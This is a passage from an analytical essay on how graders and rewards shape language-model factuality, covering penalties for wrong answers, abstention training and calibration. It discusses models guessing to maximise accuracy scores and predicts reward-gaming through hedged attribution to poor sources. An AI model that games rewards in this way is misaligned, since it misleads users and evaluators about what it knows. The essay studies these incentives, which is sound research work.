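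Figures from Vykopal and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. Depending on the assistant, credible pages supported 81% to 87% of claims about health and 53% to 67% of claims about local issues. The researchers suggest that credible information on local issues is harder to find. They also note that some answers scored zero because they relied on sites without a rating, so a low score may partly reflect how few local sites the rating service covers.

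Supporters of lists can reply that an open search does not treat outsiders equally either, because the ranking of the results determines which sources are used. A propaganda outlet with thousands of pages is more likely to appear than the historian. A list also need not count against people left off it. When the approved pages do not settle a claim, Niwa and colleagues label it "not enough information", which leaves open that the historian is right.

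This is a good reply where the institutions have published nothing on the matter, as long as whoever uses the labels doesn't treat "not enough information" as "false". It doesn't help the historian, because an approved newspaper contradicts her. She needs a way to challenge the label, such as the one Huang and colleagues built for their specialists. An auditor could then compare her photograph with the newspaper's article without first deciding whether her blog belongs on the list. Niwa and colleagues extended their list after a trial showed that annotators needed sources it lacked, but they added publicly listed companies and sites that Wikipedia already cited, so her blog would still have been excluded.

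### Four policies for a grader

An anti-reductionist would have the grader accept what a source reports unless something refutes it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule in training. A response got the full reward unless it contradicted pages from a web search, in which case it got none. For a model with four billion parameters, this reduced the share of false or unsupported claims in long answers by 43%, compared with 29% for a reward based on the share of supported claims. The final test counted unsupported claims as errors, so the model had not simply learned to invent things that no page mentions. However, only the second reward gave partial credit, so the experiment doesn't show that leniency toward unsupported claims caused the improvement. The rule also lets through fabrications that the pages don't address.

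A reductionist would want the source's track record on the subject, for which general media ratings are only a rough substitute.

A more demanding grader could require independent confirmation, as SimpleQA tries to do with its two websites. Suppose each of two sources gives the right year for a bridge 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong years. If the sources are independent, they agree on about 81% of bridges, and the agreed year is almost always right. If the second source copies the first half of the time, they agree on 91%, but about one in 18 of the agreed years is wrong. The requirement therefore protects the grader from copied errors only if somebody checks for copying, and it leaves many questions without an answer.

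The grader could also mark only whether the model reports its source accurately. "The newspaper gives the year as 1931" is true if the newspaper printed that year, so the grader can check it without deciding when the bridge opened. The same check works for the historian's date if the model attributes it to her. But a model could earn full marks by accurately reporting worthless pages, so the grader would also have to score its choice of sources.

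The table shows how each policy would treat the year 1931 in three situations.

| Policy | Only a page by an unknown author gives 1931 | The newspaper gives 1931, the website 1934 | No page gives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless refuted | Accepts it | Does not accept it | Accepts it, unless the grader also requires a source |
| Require a track record | Leaves it open | Accepts it as about 86% probable | Leaves it open |
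| Require independent confirmation | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Grade only the attributed claim | Accepts "this page gives 1931" | Accepts "the newspaper gives 1931" | Rejects any citation for the year |

A developer can use different policies for different subjects, such as accepting unrefuted sports scores but requiring confirmation for medical claims and wartime news. Under any policy, the grader should record whether a rejected claim was contradicted or merely lacked support. It should also record which source settled each claim, so that the developer can revisit those grades if the source is discredited.

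## What factuality training should reward

After a grader judges an answer, the developer must decide how many points each verdict is worth. The simplest scheme gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that this scheme is a main reason models still make things up.

### Why models guess

The first half of their argument explains why pretraining leads to errors such as invented birthdays even if the training text contains none. Suppose someone has to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random errors. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that almost never generated errors would sort the pile well, so where good sorting is impossible, the model must also generate errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that,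 roughly,

share of errors among generated statements ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

The full result subtracts two terms, which are small if wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match the training text. Birthdays meet the first condition because each person's has 364 possible wrong answers. No method can identify a birthday that the training text omits.

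A finished system need not hallucinate, since it could answer from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues also mention that models repeat falsehoods from their training text, but their proof does not cover these inherited errors.

The second half of the argument is that right-or-wrong grading after pretraining rewards guessing. A guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth may give less credit for abstaining than for an answer containing factual errors.

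Developers compare models by accuracy scores. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

A model may guess even when it has some indication that it shouldn't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before replying, the models leaned towards answering 27% of these questions, although their internal activity distinguished such questions from answerable ones well above chance. Some parts of each model pushed towards answering early in the computation, and others pushed towards abstaining later, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. Nguyen and colleagues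 call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. If they are right, a different reward could reduce guessing without teaching the model any new facts.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Here t is the confidence above which the developer wants the model to answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, its average score is

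p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Some school and university entrance exams have long used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues would state the rule in each question, so that the model can adjust to it, and would apply it to the benchmarks developers already use.

The newspaper and the website together gave odds of 6 to 1 that the bridge opened in 1931, or about 86%. With t = 0.75, answering "1931" gains 6/7 − 3/7, or about 0.43 points on average. With t = 0.9, it loses the same amount, 9/7 − 6/7. The same evidence would justify answering in a pub quiz but perhaps not when someone is about to engrave the date on a plaque. A guess among ten equally likely years would lose 2.6 points on average even at the lower threshold.

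In the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with such rules stated in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

The researchers also tried asking each model the same question twice and abstaining if the answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 under a stated penalty of 1 point.

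Asking a model the same question twice is much better at catching fabrications than errors inherited from its training data. If the model picks a year at random from ten possibilities each time, its two answers will match only 10% of the time. But if it learned the wrong year from a website, it will probably give that year both times.

Someone also has to choose the confidence threshold t. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift, and that users seldom say how confident they want a model to be.

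### Training models to abstain

The same kind of rule can serve as a reward in training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one, and varied the points for "I don't know".

| Points for abstaining | Qwen-3-4B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
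|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. The 0.3-point reward thus removed about 22 wrong answers and about 20 right ones per hundred questions. Under this reward, a model should answer only if it is more than 65% confident, and a little under half of the answers Qwen withheld would have been right. Its new behaviour is better than its old if a wrong answer does at least 0.88 times as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions.

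Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, got a better trade-off with Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model that answered using retrieved documents. They trained one version with a right-or-wrong reward and another with a reward that subtracted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for abstaining. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first version got 52.2% of questions right and 47.7% wrong, and the second got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong. The second version therefore gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

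Rewarding abstention was less successful. On one of the benchmarks, a reward of half a point for abstaining raised abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7% and lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%. But right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%, so the model lost about 1.7 right answers for each wrong answer it avoided.

### When training ends in silence

Granite learned to abstain from every question at the same reward that made Qwen more careful. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation of how this can happen. Training usually combines the reward with a pull towards the original model, which is supposed to prevent drastic changes. If the model answers a question with probability q, both forces on its decision to answer are proportional to

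q × (1 − q).

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but less than 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, neither force is strong enough to get it answering more often soon.

The slide towards abstention can begin if answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining. If the same internal settings control the decision to answer for all questions, the slide spreads to questions the model could answer well. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement. Within ten training steps of one experiment by Che and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

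Jha and colleagues describe Granite only as highly sensitive to the reward, but their results fit this account. Before training, Granite answered about 47% of the questions correctly, well below the 65% needed to make answering worthwhile, whereas Qwen answered 67.5% correctly.

Che and colleagues found another problem in a common training method, which samples several responses to each question and rescales their rewards within the group. If one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the rescaled rewards are the same whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 9. Training therefore pushes a model that has become very cautious towards a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, whatever threshold the developer intended.

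One way to limit excessive abstention is to adjust the reward during training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a method that rewards abstention more on questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly, and less when the model abstains too often overall. *KARL* (2026) reports that explicit rewards for abstention still tend to produce too many refusals.

Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question and state its confidence c. They reward correct answers and also score the confidence by the Brier rule,

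1 − (y − c)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model maximises its average score under this rule by stating the true probability that it is right. When people use the model, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below t, so a developer can use one threshold for quizzes and another for plaques without retraining. In the researchers' tests, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also found that training a model to state its confidence turned most of its errors into low-confidence ones.

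### Attribution as evasion

A model can also avoid the penalty by reporting what somebody else says. "The bridge opened in 1931" has an 86% chance of being true. "The newspaper says the bridge opened in 1931" is true if the model has read the article correctly, which we assume happens 99% of the time. With t = 0.9, the bare claim loses 0.43 points on average, while the attributed claim gains 0.99 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. With t = 0.75, the attributed claim still scores higher, gaining 0.96 points on average compared with 0.43 for the bare claim.

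But "the website says the bridge opened in 1934" also gains 0.90. A model trained this way would have no incentive to choose the better source or to assert undisputed facts outright. The user, who asked when the bridge opened, would have to judge the sources herself, probably knowing less about them than the model does. This evasion is also harder to notice than Granite's silence, because a grader would mark every such answer correct.

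None of the training experiments described above rewarded attribution, so this is a prediction. A developer could guard against it by grading the year as well as the attribution, for example with these points:

| Answer | If the year is right | If the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| States the year outright | 1 | −3 |
| Attributes the year accurately | 0.7 | −1 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a model scores best by abstaining when the year is less than 59% likely to be right, attributing the year to its source when it is 59% to 87% likely, and stating it outright above that. At 86%, attributing the year earns 0.46 points on average and stating it outright earns 0.43. The scoring also favors the newspaper, since an attributed date from the newspaper alone averages 0.53 points, compared with 0.02 for one from the website. An inaccurate attribution should lose 3 points even if the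 year is right, because otherwise the model could attach a newspaper's name to its guesses.

The numbers are arbitrary. The grader would also have to recognise when a question is about what a source said. If the user asks what the newspaper reported, the attributed claim is a complete answer and should get full marks.

A developer could also require the model to state a confidence along with the attribution, as in "the newspaper gives 1931, which is about 86% likely to be right", and score the two separately. The model would then have to judge the source as well as name it. Another option is to give the answer to a reader who has to choose a year, and reward the model when the reader chooses correctly. This would test whether the attribution helps, but a reader who already knew the date could choose correctly even if the answer was useless.

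### Whether calibration makes source tracking unnecessary

If a model's confidence is calibrated, tracking sources as well may seem unnecessary. On the usual definition, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives.

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, half from a source that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 55% of the time. On average, 75 of the claims are true. If the model assigns each claim 75% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is 20 points too low for claims from the first source and 20 points too high for claims from the second. A model that assigned 95% to claims from the first source and 55% to claims from the second would also be calibrated, and would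 be much more useful.

| Scoring | "75%" for every claim | "95%" or "55%", by source |
|---|---|---|
| Total points with t = 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Total points with t = 0.7 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| Total points with t = 0.9 | 0 | 25 |
| Average Brier score | 0.8125 | 0.8525 |

At the lowest threshold, both models answer everything, so distinguishing the sources has no benefit. At 0.7, the first model still answers everything, while the second withholds the claims from the poor source. At 0.9, the first model answers nothing, while the second still gives the 50 claims from the good source.

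The reliabilist's best reply is that these scores already reward the model for telling the sources apart, even though the grader never looks at a source. The model might separate the claims by subject, style or anything else that indicates how likely they are to be true, without remembering the newspaper's name. A model that says "75%" throughout fails at discrimination, which means telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats discrimination and calibration as separate goals, and found that training targets based on rules like Brier's preserved both. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, deducts points for giving the same confidence every time. One model it tested reported nearly 100% confidence in all twelve of its answers and got eight right.

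This is a good reply for training purposes, but the incentive may be weak. The 0.04 difference in average Brier score is the square of the 20-point error. If the sources were right 80% and 70% of the time, the difference would be only 0.0025, and a model might never learn to distinguish them.

The reply is less convincing once the user finds new evidence. Suppose the model says that 1931 is 86% likely, and the user then finds the newspaper's article. She can't tell whether to become more confident, because the 86% may already be based on that article. If the newspaper retracts the date, she won't know how to revise the 86% either, as the case of the discredited reporter showed. If the model is well calibrated, she can judge how much to rely on its answer today, but she needs to know the source to combine that answer with new evidence.

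### What each position would reward

None of the philosophers proposed a reward for language models, so the table shows what their positions seem to imply. The last row gives the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, for comparison.

| Position | Inherited error | Lucky guess | False citation | Abstention | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-reductionism | No penalty unless the model ignored a defeater | Penalty | Penalty | Small penalty if the model had an unopposed report | Partly tested |
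| Reductionism | Penalty if the model was more confident than the source's record warranted | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty; credit if no source had a known record | Partly tested |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Penalty if the source was unreliable or the model had no reason to trust it | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty | Only argued for |
| Reliabilism | Penalty that rises with stated confidence | Credit for the one answer, but a loss on average for confident guessing | Penalty for a separate false claim | Not needed in training; the system applies a threshold later | Confidence rewards tested |
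| Assurance view | Penalty for a bare claim, less for an accurate attribution | Penalty for vouching without grounds | Largest penalty | No penalty | Only argued for |
| Penalty rule | −t/(1 − t) | 1 point | No penalty unless the grader checks citations | 0 points | Tested in grading; similar rewards tested in training |

The anti-reductionist entry is partly tested because Chen and colleagues' reward penalised only claims that the search results contradicted, although these included inherited errors. The reductionist entry refers to Zhou and colleagues' method, which rewarded models for using other models' past records but did not tie the penalty for each error to its source's record.

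Training should penalize errors that a model inherits from a source, even one it had no reason to doubt, because the penalty can teach it which sources are more reliable. This may seem unfair, but a reward doesn't have to express blame. With t = 0.75, answers taken from the newspaper gain 0.6 points on average, and answers taken from the website lose 0.6. A model trained with that difference can learn to prefer the newspaper, provided the reference is more accurate than either source. If the developer waived the penalty whenever the model had repeated a page faithfully, the website's false dates would not lower the model's score.

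Lucky guesses are harder to penalise, because the grader would have to know that they were guesses. The penalty rule gives full marks for Answer D (1931, guessed) and relies on the model losing points on its other guesses, so it works poorly on questions that are easy to guess. A developer could also reward the reasoning behind an answer. Wei and colleagues tested this and found that the simple three-way reward generally worked better than more complicated designs. Their result doesn't rule out checking whether a correct answer had any support, because good reasoning isn't the same as having a source.

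The developer can penalize false citations with the same arithmetic as wrong answers. If a citation that supports the claim adds 0.2 points and one that doesn't subtracts 1.8, the model gains by citing a page only when it is more than 90% sure the page supports the claim. That would discourage Answer E, which cites a page without the date, but not post-rationalization, because the cited page would still contain the date.
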